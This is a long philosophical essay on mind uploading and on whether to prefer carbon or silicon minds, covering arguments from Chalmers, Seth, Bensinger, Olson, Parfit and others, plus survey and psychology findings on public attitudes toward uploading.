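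The test doesn't work for carbon in this form. The quantity would be the share of a person's brain that is silicon, which is already zero for everyone, so nobody can lower it. But we can reverse the starting point, as De Brigard did. Suppose Beth's sister learns from an old hospital record that surgeons replaced all her neurons with silicon ones when she was three. She has felt like herself ever since. Surgeons now offer to change the neurons back, with no risk.

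She might shrug and decline. In that case she wanted to stay as she was, and she was wrong to call this a preference for carbon. Or she might be horrified and choose the operation, which would be good evidence that she does mind what she is made of, especially if she has nothing else to gain. Her answer now is only a prediction, and people aren't very good at predicting such things. The same test works for an enthusiast about uploading. Suppose he learns that he has always been an upload and could have a living body that never ages. He might care about being digital if he would stay where he is, but if he would take the body, he mostly wanted a longer life.

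Someone who would stay carbon if she were carbon, and silicon if she were silicon, can be consistent, because she wants to keep what she has. Bostrom and Ord's test shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified. Calling such a preference a bias implies that it is inappropriate, and Cohen would deny that it always is. De Brigard's students may have been loyal to their lives in the same way, but his experiment can't distinguish loyalty from a reluctance to change that they would disown if they noticed it. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also mentions risk aversion, and a person who refuses to change because the unknown seems risky has a derived preference.

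Some people probably have a preference for carbon that survives all of this. But the examples of the engine, the watch and the reversed machine suggest that when people set aside their doubts about uploading, much of what remains is attachment to their own lives and to the people in them.

### When the thing someone wants doesn't exist

torekp set aside desires for things that don't exist, as hard cases for the theory. They matter here, because many people who refuse to upload believe in a soul that wouldn't follow them into the machine.

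Ann's false beliefs are easy to deal with because she wants to survive, and she will still want that if she learns that uploading is safer than she thought. But if a man wants to keep his soul with him and there are no souls, correcting his beliefs about how to keep it isn't enough, because the thing he wants to keep doesn't exist.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem in machines. An "ontology" here is an agent's model of what the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things in its model, and it then adopts a better model without those things, it faces an "ontological crisis". A machine that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Give it quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic or even clearly defined, and it's no longer obvious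 what it should do.

De Blanc's solution is to match each state in the new model to the states in the old one that it most resembles, and to let it inherit their value:

new value of a state = sum of (probability that it matches each old state) × (value of that old state).

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and it wants to be at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five places. A program searched for the matching between the old and new models that made their predictions about moving and seeing agree most closely. It matched the two right-hand ends almost perfectly, so the agent still wants to be at the right end, as most people would expect.

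Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places. The program matched the new middle place about half to the old second place and half to the old third, so by the same formula the middle is worth about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The new second place is still worth 1, but the agent now also values standing in the middle about half as much, though it had never thought of the middle as a separate place.

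The right end was easy because one thing in the new model did everything that the old thing had done. A soul is supposed to think and feel, make a man the same person from one year to the next, and leave the body at death, and perhaps God made it. If there is no soul, his brain does the thinking, his memories and character might help make him the same person, and nothing leaves the body at death. He could decide that he cared about his stream of experience, and accept uploading if he thinks the stream would continue. He could decide that he cared about the living creature God made, and refuse more firmly than before. The wish might also fade.

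As the commenter who answered Bensinger pointed out, someone who loses such a belief might accept uploading or might come to value carbon, and it isn't clear that there is always a fact about which correctly translates the old preference. A friend who tells the man that he "really" wanted his experience to continue, or "really" wanted to keep his flesh, may be choosing for him.

De Blanc notes that people face such crises too, and says we should find out how they deal with them. Writers on LessWrong have suggested that people mostly avoid the problem by keeping their everyday picture of selves, other people and objects, and using physics only when they need it. For example, people can love a grandmother without working out which movements of particles make her up, but this approach stops working well if someone offers to copy her.

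Beth's sister could have a small crisis of her own even without believing in souls. She prefers living tissue, but engineers might one day offer her artificial-protein neurons that don't grow or divide, or living cells with silicon parts inside. Everything she had met before was either living or not living. These might fall somewhere in between, and she may find that she half wants them.

### What should other minds be made of?

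So far the sister has been talking about her own body. Some people also want other minds to be carbon, including minds that will exist long after they die. That preference can't rest on fear of the scanner or attachment to one's own hands, but it can rest on doubt that silicon minds would be conscious. Someone who expects a silicon future to contain no experience has an excellent reason to oppose it.

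The preference looks worse without that doubt. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings have the same moral status if they work in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. They compare a mind's material to a person's skin colour. If a computer worked like a human being and had the same experience, its pain would count as much, but the principle doesn't imply that computers can be conscious.

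A commenter on *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood (post 1 of 3)* imagined that we discover two distant galaxies, one with carbon-based people very like us and the other with people just as similar to us but built on silicon. The commenter asked whether we would grieve less for the silicon people if both galaxies were destroyed, and thought that an argument good enough to defeat racism should also defeat a preference for carbon.

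The sister can accept the principle and keep much of her preference. She can't count a silicon person's pain for less, but she can still decide whom to marry and what kind of body to live in. But suppose a man agrees that all races have equal moral status and adds that he would simply like future people to be white. Few of us would treat that as a harmless taste. If she says she would simply like future people to be carbon, she needs to explain why her preference is different.

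She could reply that skin colour has nothing to do with what it's like to be someone, whereas the material of a mind might. That reply is fair while the question about consciousness is open, but she can't use it after the stipulation test, in which she had to suppose that silicon minds have the same experiences. So her preference looks most like racial prejudice under the same assumption that makes it look basic.

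In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected a comparison of this sort for people who favour human beings over other animals. He argued that "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself, whereas racists seldom offer "he's white" alone and instead claim, falsely, that the other race is stupid or dangerous. He also thought there was no cosmic point of view from which human beings matter too much to themselves. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better if they took charge of us or got rid of us. If some human beings agreed, he thought it would be fair to ask them which side they were on.

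This is a strong defence of loyalty to human beings, but the sister can use it only if she can say who counts as human. Beth's husband was born in a hospital, remembers his wedding, and still argues about football. If being human means sharing our history and way of life, he counts, and Williams gives her no reason to prefer carbon. If it means belonging to a biological species, he may no longer be human. Williams's argument doesn't settle which of these she is loyal to. And if silicon people had their own way of life, they could presumably be as partial to one another as she is to us.

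Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about distant descendants, though people can easily mistake this for a disagreement about silicon. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a blog post, quotes Hanson as saying that future AIs with human-level abilities will be "literally our descendants". He says that an instinct to fight them because they are strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. Yudkowsky thinks that AIs are likely to end up with values that have nothing to do with ours, and he objects to their replacing us for that reason, not because they are made of silicon.

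Hanson asks which of the influences that made you are part of what you value, and which are random errors you would rather remove. At one extreme, you could keep every accident that shaped your tastes. At the other, you could see yourself as a product of natural selection and treat anything that won't help your descendants survive as an error. On that view, a preference for carbon descendants is an error if silicon ones would survive better.

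But it's an error only for someone who wants successful descendants above all else, and hardly anyone does. People use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood themselves. Natural selection may explain why a woman loves her children, but it doesn't follow that she loves them in order to spread her genes. The blog post accepts something similar about sex, which people often want for its own sake even though selection favoured it for its results.

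The post's author still leans towards Hanson because he thinks people tend to overstate how many of their goals are basic. He suspects that his own preferences about descendants are partly means to something else, so he is trying to be a little more accepting of uploads that preserve him imperfectly. He also resists calling AIs either completely our descendants or not our descendants at all, because he cares how much of his genes and culture they would carry, which is a matter of degree. This is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain preference, though a general tendency to overstate basic goals is weak evidence about any particular person.

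Beth's sister could separate the two questions by imagining who might inherit the Earth. Say the candidates are living people who share her values, living people who enjoy cruelty, silicon people who share her values, and silicon people who enjoy cruelty. If she would rather leave the world to the kind silicon people than to the cruel living ones, she cares more about her heirs' values than about their material. She could find out whether she cares about their material at all by comparing the kind silicon people with the kind living ones, supposing both groups are equally conscious and happy.

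## Would an upload be conscious, and would it be you?

When her relatives asked Beth's sister to suppose that a silicon mind would be conscious and would still be her, they skipped the two questions most people want answered first. Ann, who refuses because she doubts that uploading works, has combined both questions in a single number. She will upload only if her chance of surviving, *p*, is above 0.6, and

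*p* = (chance that the upload is conscious) × (chance that it is Ann, if it is conscious).

If she puts these at 0.8 and 0.7, *p* is 0.56 and she refuses. An argument that raised either by 0.1 would change her answer. But she needs separate arguments for the two, because a conscious upload might be a new person who wrongly remembers being Ann.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Chalmers thinks they are closer to the truth than people who say only biological systems can be conscious. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons produce it either, and he sees no difference in principle that would allow only one of them to do so.

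His main argument uses gradual replacement. Suppose Beth's husband uploaded this way, and each silicon device responded to the same inputs with the same outputs as the neuron it replaced.

1. Each device affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did, so he behaves as he would have behaved anyway. If he said he was conscious before, he still says so.
2. During the process, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
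3. Suppose it vanishes when technicians replace one particular part. They could have replaced that part in ten smaller pieces. Then either his consciousness would have faded over the ten pieces, or one piece would have switched it off, and we can divide that piece again. In the end, his whole experience would have to depend on a single neuron or something even smaller, which is very hard to believe.
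4. Suppose it fades. Halfway through, he might see only in black and white while still praising the red of the tomatoes and believing that nothing has changed. He would be conscious but wildly wrong about his own experience, although his mind was working as well as ever.
5. So his consciousness most likely stays, even when he has no neurons left.

If this is right, consciousness is what Chalmers calls an "organizational invariant", a property that any system with the same organisation shares. Being a computer is such a property, because a simulated computer really does compute. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so wetness is not an organizational invariant.

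The argument depends mostly on its claim about fading. People can be wrong about their own minds, and some of those who accepted a swapped photograph explained a choice they hadn't made. But losing track of one choice between two strangers' faces is a smaller mistake than failing to notice the loss of colour, as Beth's husband would have. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument is circular. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the husband's experience would change as he lost the tissue, and he might not notice, because an experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The objection is fair, although Chalmers says only that fading is implausible, not impossible.

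### The biological view

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get fluent answers, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and he thought brains produce minds through their biology, much as stomachs digest food. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as Beth's husband understood English even though no single neuron in his brain did.

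The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives a more detailed case for the biological view. He thinks only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth sees no such division between software and hardware in a brain, where chemicals spread through the tissue, connections keep changing, and each neuron has to keep itself alive. He adds that a computer could wait a microsecond or a million years between two steps and still be running the same program, but a living brain can't pause.

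Seth also borrows the idea of "mortal computation" from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A program can outlive the machine it runs on because computers use a lot of energy to correct small errors. Brains use too little energy to do this. Seth argues that if brains compute anything, the computation probably can't be separated from the tissue.

These points lead to an objection to the first step of Chalmers's argument, the claim that a silicon device could do exactly what a neuron does. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes straight through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, and a chip doesn't produce that waste. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth says the replacement argument therefore "fails at its first hurdle". In his academic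 article, he says more cautiously that such points make functionalism less plausible without disproving it.

The more careful version seems right. A chip doesn't need to produce waste to calculate when a neuron would have fired to clear it. Seth could answer that the calculation would only be approximate, but a fever or a strong coffee also changes how neurons fire, and people stay conscious. With approximate replacements, Beth's husband might not behave exactly as he would have, but he might still behave as he does on an ordinary day. The biological details suggest that uploading would be much harder than it sounds, but they don't clearly show that silicon can't be conscious.

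Several critics think proponents of the biological view have trouble saying what living things have that a machine must lack. The blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* complains that it often isn't clear which property this is, or why it matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological view but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on the theory that brains work by making predictions.

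Even if the biological view is true, it doesn't support a preference for carbon as such. Seth says that life need not be carbon-based, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Someone who rejects silicon for Seth's reasons should not object to a living artificial brain, whatever its chemistry.

No instrument can detect consciousness, so neither side can check whether it is right. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people will believe. But the friends and relatives would behave the same way even if their consciousness had faded as parts of their brains were replaced, so their behaviour wouldn't show that they were still conscious.

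### Losing experience to a software update

Even if functionalism is true, an upload might lose its conscious experience after the operation. A commenter on Bensinger's essay described how this could happen and, from memory, credited the idea to Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer.

Suppose the scan went perfectly, but the computer that runs Beth's husband also optimizes the simulation for speed. It trains a smaller network to reproduce the inputs and outputs of a group of simulated neurons, then replaces the group with that network. It also skips any calculation that doesn't affect what he is about to do. After thousands of these changes he still argues about football and says he is conscious, but by now the program may resemble a chatbot that has learned to say so. His claim would be very little evidence that he is still conscious, because the program got those words from a man who was conscious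 when he said them.

Chalmers's argument doesn't cover the husband's case, because it assumes that the brain's organisation is preserved neuron by neuron, not just its behaviour. One could try to repeat the argument with technicians replacing a thousand neurons with one small program, then a million, until a single program did the work of the whole brain. He would behave the same at every stage, so it might again seem most plausible that his experience stays. We would then have to conclude that anything that behaves like him is conscious, however it works inside.

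Few functionalists would accept that. They can reply that fading was implausible only because it left a conscious man with false beliefs about his own experience. After enough computational savings, there may be no one left to have the beliefs, only a program that produces the sentences. I think this is a good reply, but it implies that some savings are harmless while others end the person's consciousness, and nobody has a theory for telling which. The commenter worried that someone could make the second kind by accident when moving an upload to a newer processor. Someone could also make them while deliberately shrinking the program, which whoever pays for the electricity has a reason to do. So even a convinced functionalist can have a good reason to be wary of uploading.

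### Doorways and teleporters

Bensinger's essay is mainly about the other part of Ann's doubt, whether she should expect to have the upload's experiences. His teleporter rebuilds a traveller from Earth on a space station, in a room just like the one she left. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. What a person experiences depends only on the states of their brain.
2. The teleporter gives the traveller the same series of brain states that she would have had if she had walked through a doorway.
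3. So if her experience continues through doorways but ends at teleporters, something outside her brain must make the difference.
4. That could only be something like the "Cartesian Ghost", an observer outside the brain who might fail to follow her.
5. There is no such observer.
6. So she should expect to wake up on the station, just as she would expect to see the next room after walking through a doorway.

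To reach the same conclusion about uploading, he also needs functionalism, which he accepts, to show that a silicon brain can have the same experiences. He grants that things would be different if carbon and silicon couldn't be made to work in the same way, but he considers that idea crazy.

Bensinger thinks that breaking a causal link between brain states can't end anyone's experience if the states themselves stay the same. Others would say that experience continues only through a special causal link between one brain state and the next, which walking through a doorway preserves and teleporting breaks. Bensinger compares this to being told that as soon as a purple hat comes into existence on Pluto, your stream of consciousness will end and an exact duplicate with all your memories will take over. You wouldn't worry, because the hat does nothing to your brain.

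He also asks how we should feel if neuroscientists discovered that people die every night and new people wake up in their beds, or if physicists discovered that the universe vanishes and an exact copy replaces it millions of times a second. He thinks mourning would be silly. If that is what the teleporter does, we have been through it all our lives and already know what it is like. He compares us to characters in a film, who wouldn't notice if someone put blank frames between the pictures.

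These cases make the teleporter less frightening, but they don't prove that it is safe. If sleep ended people, nobody could report it, because the new person would wake up remembering yesterday and say that everything was fine.

If a machine makes two copies of a traveller, Bensinger says she should expect both futures. He means that there will be two people who each remember being her, neither with a better claim to be her, and not that she will see two rooms at once. Another commenter suggested an example that makes this less strange. Suppose a machine will copy you next week, and afterwards you will sit a physics exam while your copy sits a chemistry exam. You want both results to be good, so you should revise for both. Revising for both seems plainly right, although it is less clear that you should "expect" to sit both exams.

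### Organisms, replicas and novels

Bensinger moves too quickly from "something outside the brain states" to an imaginary observer. Chalmers asks us to imagine a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, a brain in the right state would still exist, but it seems that Chalmers would be dead. He and the twin are two people for the same reason that two identical coins are two coins, and that reason doesn't involve an imaginary observer. Bensinger could consistently reply that Chalmers should expect to carry on as the twin, but most people in Chalmers's position wouldn't find that very comforting.

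In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson offers a more ordinary candidate for what the teleporter destroys, since he thinks people are material things, most likely animals. A material thing can replace all its parts over the years, but it can't survive losing them all at once, which is why nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. Scanning a person may kill the animal or leave it unharmed, but it doesn't turn the animal into information and move it to a computer. Nobody could truthfully say of a computer that it was once an embryo. On this view, a man who refuses the teleporter because it would kill him may be thinking of the death of an animal rather than the loss of a ghost.

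Olson also describes awkward consequences of thinking that a scan can move a person. If technicians ran the same scan on two computers, both uploads would have an equal claim to be the original, but one person can't be two people. If the original survives only when there is exactly one copy, then a Martian who secretly scanned your brain tonight and ran a copy would end your existence without touching you. In another story, the British Wittgenstein Society and the Austrian one each have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British want only a replica, so that they can ask it questions and spare the man himself. The Austrians want the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. It seems that both would have to do exactly the same thing.

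Bensinger's argument is also weaker for uploading than for teleporters. As another commenter pointed out, arguing against souls doesn't show that running the right program is enough to be conscious, or to be a particular person. Someone can think, as Seth does, that the mind is entirely physical and that the physics of living tissue matters to it. They could agree with everything Bensinger says about the teleporter, which rebuilds the same kind of matter, and still refuse to become silicon.

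In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) recalls wondering as a child how his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line, and why the paper was still there afterwards. The paper stays where it is, and the machine sends instructions for printing another. A novelist who wants her novel to survive will be happy with any copy, but a painter whose original burns won't feel the same way about a copy of the painting. Goldwater argues that uploading could preserve a mind only if the mind is like the novel, an abstract type that can have many copies. In that case, two uploads of Ann would be one person, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are one book. If her mind is more like the painting, a scan can produce only a replica.

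Goldwater takes no side on which it is, but Olson thinks that a person couldn't be a type, because types don't change. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change, but the square pattern doesn't become a circular one. People do change, for example when they fall asleep and wake up. If a person is instead one particular run of a program on one particular machine, then a person is a particular thing, like the painting, and can't be faxed.

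### Is gradual replacement safer?

Selective optimists think that a person could survive gradual replacement of the brain but not scan-and-copy uploading. Weber defends this middle position in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. Gradual replacement may resemble the restoration of a painting, which can survive having a little of it replaced every year.

Chalmers gives an argument for the optimistic half. Suppose technicians replace 1% of Ann's brain every month for 100 months. If she is still Ann after each month's work, then she is still Ann at the end. Anyone who denies this has to say that a 1% change killed her or that she died gradually, although our brains replace their own matter all the time and we don't think this kills us.

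But Chalmers also gives an argument that a person would not survive scan-and-copy uploading. If technicians scanned Ann without harming her, we would naturally say that the woman still in the chair was Ann and that the upload was a copy. It is hard to see how destroying the woman would make the upload Ann. He is unsure enough to hesitate before a destructive scan, but says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological body.

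Wiley and Koene reject this compromise. They compare both methods with a third method, instant replacement, in which the devices take over from all the neurons at the same moment.

Wiley and Koene conclude that the distance between the original brain and the new one makes no difference to whether the person survives. Scan-and-copy moves the person across the room, but instant replacement, which seems to leave them in place, also involves movement, because a device can't occupy exactly the same space as the neuron it replaces. Each device sits perhaps 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre away, and over the whole brain these jumps add up to hundreds of kilometres or more. It would be very odd if a person survived a jump of a metre and died in a jump of a metre and a millimetre. It would be equally odd if someone 30 metres away were partly the old person and partly a new one, when the finished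 brain is the same.

They say the same about speed, and see no rate of replacement at which survival could turn into death. Even replacing a brain over 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons a second. Doing it in one day would mean about a million a second, and replacing them all at once is a small step from there.

Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a few parts of your car each year, you keep your car, but if the mechanics throw everything away and build the same model from new parts, you have a new car. His explanation is that a lasting object must cause its own later states, and new parts can help with this only after they have worked in it long enough to count as old parts.

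He illustrates the idea with an object that has 100 parts, where a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If *r* is the number of parts replaced in each unit of time, then once the process is under way

share of the work done by old parts = (100 − 3*r*)%.

When *r* is 1, old parts do 97% of the work. They do 85% when *r* is 5 and 70% when it is 10. If someone replaces all the parts at once, the old parts do none of the work, and Weber thinks the original object is gone.

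For brains, this makes the methods really different, but it isn't obvious that the difference matters to anyone's survival. A silicon neuron would presumably need some time to become an old part of Ann, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could measure that time, and Ann wouldn't feel any difference. Weber's argument also depends on the claim that a person lasts only as long as the brain that supports their mind. He thinks this is the most standard view of personal identity, but Bensinger would reject it.

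Weber also has to accept either that survival stops at some exact speed or that at some speeds it is unclear whether the person survives. He points out that we already accept this kind of vagueness elsewhere. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but there are heaps. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the question here is whether gradual replacement and scan-and-copy differ at all. That is true, but heaps also show that many small steps can add up to a real difference, so Wiley and Koene can't use a series of small steps to prove that the two procedures don't differ. Their remaining argument is that it is simpler to suppose they don't.

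I think Weber shows that someone who would accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan needn't be confused, though he doesn't show that they are right. Wiley and Koene argue only that the two methods succeed or fail together, so someone who is sure that scanning kills could use their argument to refuse gradual replacement as well.

### Does it matter whether you survive?

Even if Olson is right that the animal dies in the scanner, dreading the scanner might still be a mistake. Parfit argued for something like this in *Reasons and Persons*.

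Suppose surgeons can move each half of your brain into a new body, and either half would be enough to carry on your memories and character. If only the left half survives the operation, it seems that you survive. If both halves survive, you can't be both of the resulting people, because you are only one person, and neither has a better claim to be you. So, strictly speaking, neither of them is you. But it would be strange to fear this as much as death, because each of the two people has everything you would have kept if only one half had survived.

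Parfit concluded that what matters is being connected to someone in the future by memory, character and intentions, rather than being the same person as them. He called this connection "relation R". You can have this relation to two people, and it comes in degrees.

This would help Bensinger with the problem about novels and paintings, because his view would no longer require any single thing to travel from the brain to the computer, only that the upload be the right kind of successor.

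Karnofsky puts the view bluntly in *What counts as death?*. He says a new person replaces him every moment, and he cares about his future selves for much the same reasons he cares about his friends. His future selves share his personality and will carry on his projects and relationships. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. If someone joined half of his brain to half of a stranger's, he would care about the resulting person more than about a stranger but less than about himself in an hour. He advises people who find this horrifying to try believing it for a week, and guesses they will soon feel normal. They may well, but people can also get used to false beliefs.

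Gäb, in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, agrees that personal identity isn't what matters but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He cares whether a future being's experiences will be his, not whether it has his memories and character. He says this question has a definite answer from the inside, because after he presses the upload button his stream of consciousness will either go on or stop. But he thinks we can't work out which from any known fact about brains, bodies or information. An upload would remember his life and say it was him whether or not his consciousness had continued.

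### Which parts are questions of fact?

Whether a chip can do the work of a neuron is a factual question that engineers may one day answer. There is presumably also a fact about whether an upload feels anything, even if nobody can measure it. Seth says social agreement can't settle whether a machine is conscious, and Ann can't settle it by redefining a word either. If she refuses because she thinks an upload would feel nothing, she may be wrong.

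It is less clear that there is always a fact about survival. Suppose Olson and Bensinger watch a traveller use the teleporter. They agree that the machine destroys a human animal at noon, and that a minute later someone on the space station is conscious and remembers the animal's breakfast. They also agree about the position of every atom and what every conscious being feels. But Olson says the traveller is dead, while Bensinger says the traveller should have expected to wake up on the station.

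Bensinger insists that he is making a prediction, not defining a word. He asks people who find copying mysterious which physical fact they think they are missing. But someone can ask him the same question, since Olson also predicts that a person with the traveller's memories will wake up on the station. When Bensinger tells the traveller not to be afraid, he seems to be adding advice about what to care about.

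Gäb would say that there is a further fact about whether the later experiences are hers. If so, using the teleporter is a gamble on that fact. Bensinger has a good reply, which is that our brains would convince us there was such a fact whether or not there was one, so our conviction isn't evidence for it. That doesn't prove that there is no such fact, but it leaves us without much reason to believe in one.

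So people can refuse the teleporter with or without making a mistake. A man who expects darkness because he imagines that an inner observer will be left behind is wrong about the world, and Bensinger's argument may change his mind. But a woman might say that she knows who will wake up and what that person will remember, and that she still wants this animal to go on living. She has made no mistake about physics, though her answers may turn out to be inconsistent if her friends ask whether she would feel the same after learning that sleep replaced her every night.

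This also affects Ann's calculation. She put the chance that a conscious upload would be her at 0.7. If there is no further fact about whether it would be her, 0.7 can't be the chance of anything. It might instead describe how much she cares about a conscious successor with her memories, compared with certain survival. In that case she values such a successor at 70 instead of 100, and uploading is worth

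0.8 × 70 = 56,

which is still less than the 60 she gives to staying in her body. Evidence about silicon could still correct the 0.8. An argument about teleporters might change the 70, but there may be no true figure for her to get wrong.

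## What do people say about uploading, and what moves their answers?

Ann doesn't know whether an upload would be conscious or whether it would be her, and professional philosophers disagree about both. In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers, most of them working in English-speaking countries, completed a survey that included four relevant questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you survive a teleporter that rebuilds you from new matter? | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
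| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | 13.3% | 76.9% | 9.7% |
| Would you choose to be immortal? | 44.9% | 41.3% | 13.6% |

These figures include philosophers who only lean towards an answer.

In a survey of philosophers, those who thought people survive the teleporter tended to think they survive uploading too (the correlation was 0.65). But overall, 54% said that uploading is death, compared with 40% for the teleporter. A teleported person is still made of carbon, so some of the 14-point difference probably comes from doubts about silicon. In the same survey, 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected this.

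The view that people survive uploading had a correlation of 0.36 with the belief that AI systems can be conscious, and the same correlation with the belief that personal identity depends on psychological ties such as memory. Both halves of Ann's doubt therefore seem to matter about equally to philosophers.

Philosophers' answers about the teleporter look fairly settled. Their answers to a puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had already seen a similar puzzle. The surveyors found no significant effect of this kind between the teleporter question and one about personal identity. Among philosophers who had also answered in 2009, the share choosing survival fell only from 39.5% to 35.9%, though some may have switched in each direction.

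The teleporter and uploading questions are about what would happen to a person, not what the philosophers want. Someone who agrees with Parfit might say that uploading is death but not mind much. The immortality question comes closer to a preference, but the figures in the table are misleading. A random sixth of respondents had to answer that question, the others could choose to, and those who volunteered were keener on living forever. Among those who had to answer, 37% would choose immortality and 44% wouldn't. So a philosopher who turns down uploading may not object to silicon and may just not want to live that long.

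Philosophers are about as willing to enter the experience machine as Weijers's students were. De Brigard's reversed version suggests that some people refuse mainly because they are attached to the life they already have.

### Judging a scientist who uploads

Researchers know much less about what everyone else thinks. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on public attitudes and found only two published studies of uploading, both from the same group in Helsinki.

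*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people in total. Everyone read a story about a scientist who fills his bloodstream with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When they finish, his body drops to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on seven-point scales.

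In one of the studies, 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, each read one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist uploaded himself into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers thought people might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because these are more like us. They tested this with a statistic called F, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. F would usually be close to 1 if the destination made no difference, and it would have to reach about 2.7 to be statistically significant. It was 1.45, so the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

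The researchers found no significant difference in how much people condemned the scientist, whether the mind went into a computer or into the living tissue of a chimpanzee's brain. They concluded that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. This might seem to show that people don't care whether a mind runs on carbon or silicon.

That goes further than the result allows, because only about 40 people read each version. With groups of that size, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.63 standard deviations, which is bigger than the average effect of showing people something alongside pleasant or unpleasant things. Becoming a chimpanzee also has drawbacks unrelated to what chimpanzees are made of, so people might have preferred living tissue but disliked the idea of life as an ape, and the two effects could have cancelled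 out.

The questions were also about whether the scientist had acted wrongly. Beth's sister might think that adults may do what they like with their own brains, and so judge that he did nothing wrong, but still never want to do the same herself.

In all four studies, people who cared more about purity condemned the scientist more, and people who knew and liked science fiction condemned him less. The studies measured concern for purity with a questionnaire about morality, which had items such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". In the last two studies, people who were more easily disgusted by sexual things, such as overhearing strangers having sex, also condemned him more. Disgust at sources of disease, such as dog mess, made no difference.

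These links are real but not very strong. In the final study, with 303 Finnish students, each extra point on the seven-point scale of sexual disgust went with 0.17 points less approval. The predicted difference between the most and least easily disgusted people possible is therefore

6 × 0.17 ≈ 1 point

on the seven-point approval scale. The main predictors explained about 9% of the variation in that study, and the best model in any of the studies explained about a third.

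The researchers also asked people directly how disgusting or "dirty" they found what the scientist did. The reported averages were below 3 out of 7, so most people can't have been revolted. The link with sexual disgust may reflect the general moral outlook of people who are easily disgusted more than disgust at this particular story.

Another 221 library visitors read versions that varied whether the scientist's heart stopped as well as his brain, and whether he described how he felt afterwards. Neither change had a detectable effect. People who were more anxious about death approved of him more, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for disgust.

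Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and infer that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide. But they describe high scores on their suicide scale as indicating approval of suicide. If that is correct, people who approved of suicide were more accepting of uploading, and the inference fails. These people may have seen uploading as a kind of suicide and not objected, or they may be reluctant to condemn what people do with their own lives.

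### Machiavellians and believers

Laakasuo et al. (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, surveyed 1,007 English-speaking adults. People high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own gain, viewed uploading more favourably. Utilitarian attitudes, roughly the tendency to judge actions by their results, accounted for part of the link. Psychopathy didn't predict approval. Laakasuo et al. take this as support for a worry among AI safety researchers that uploading might appeal mostly to selfish people, who would then abuse it. This is a lot to conclude from opinions about uploading, since people can approve of it without wanting to do it themselves, let alone be among the first.

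*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) uses other answers from the same 1,007 people, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier study. On a seven-point scale, average approval of the scientist was 4.58 among people who thought nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who weren't sure, and 3.91, still close to neutral, among believers in some kind of afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly less. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounts for about 4% of the variation in approval. The researchers hadn't registered these analyses in advance and call them exploratory.

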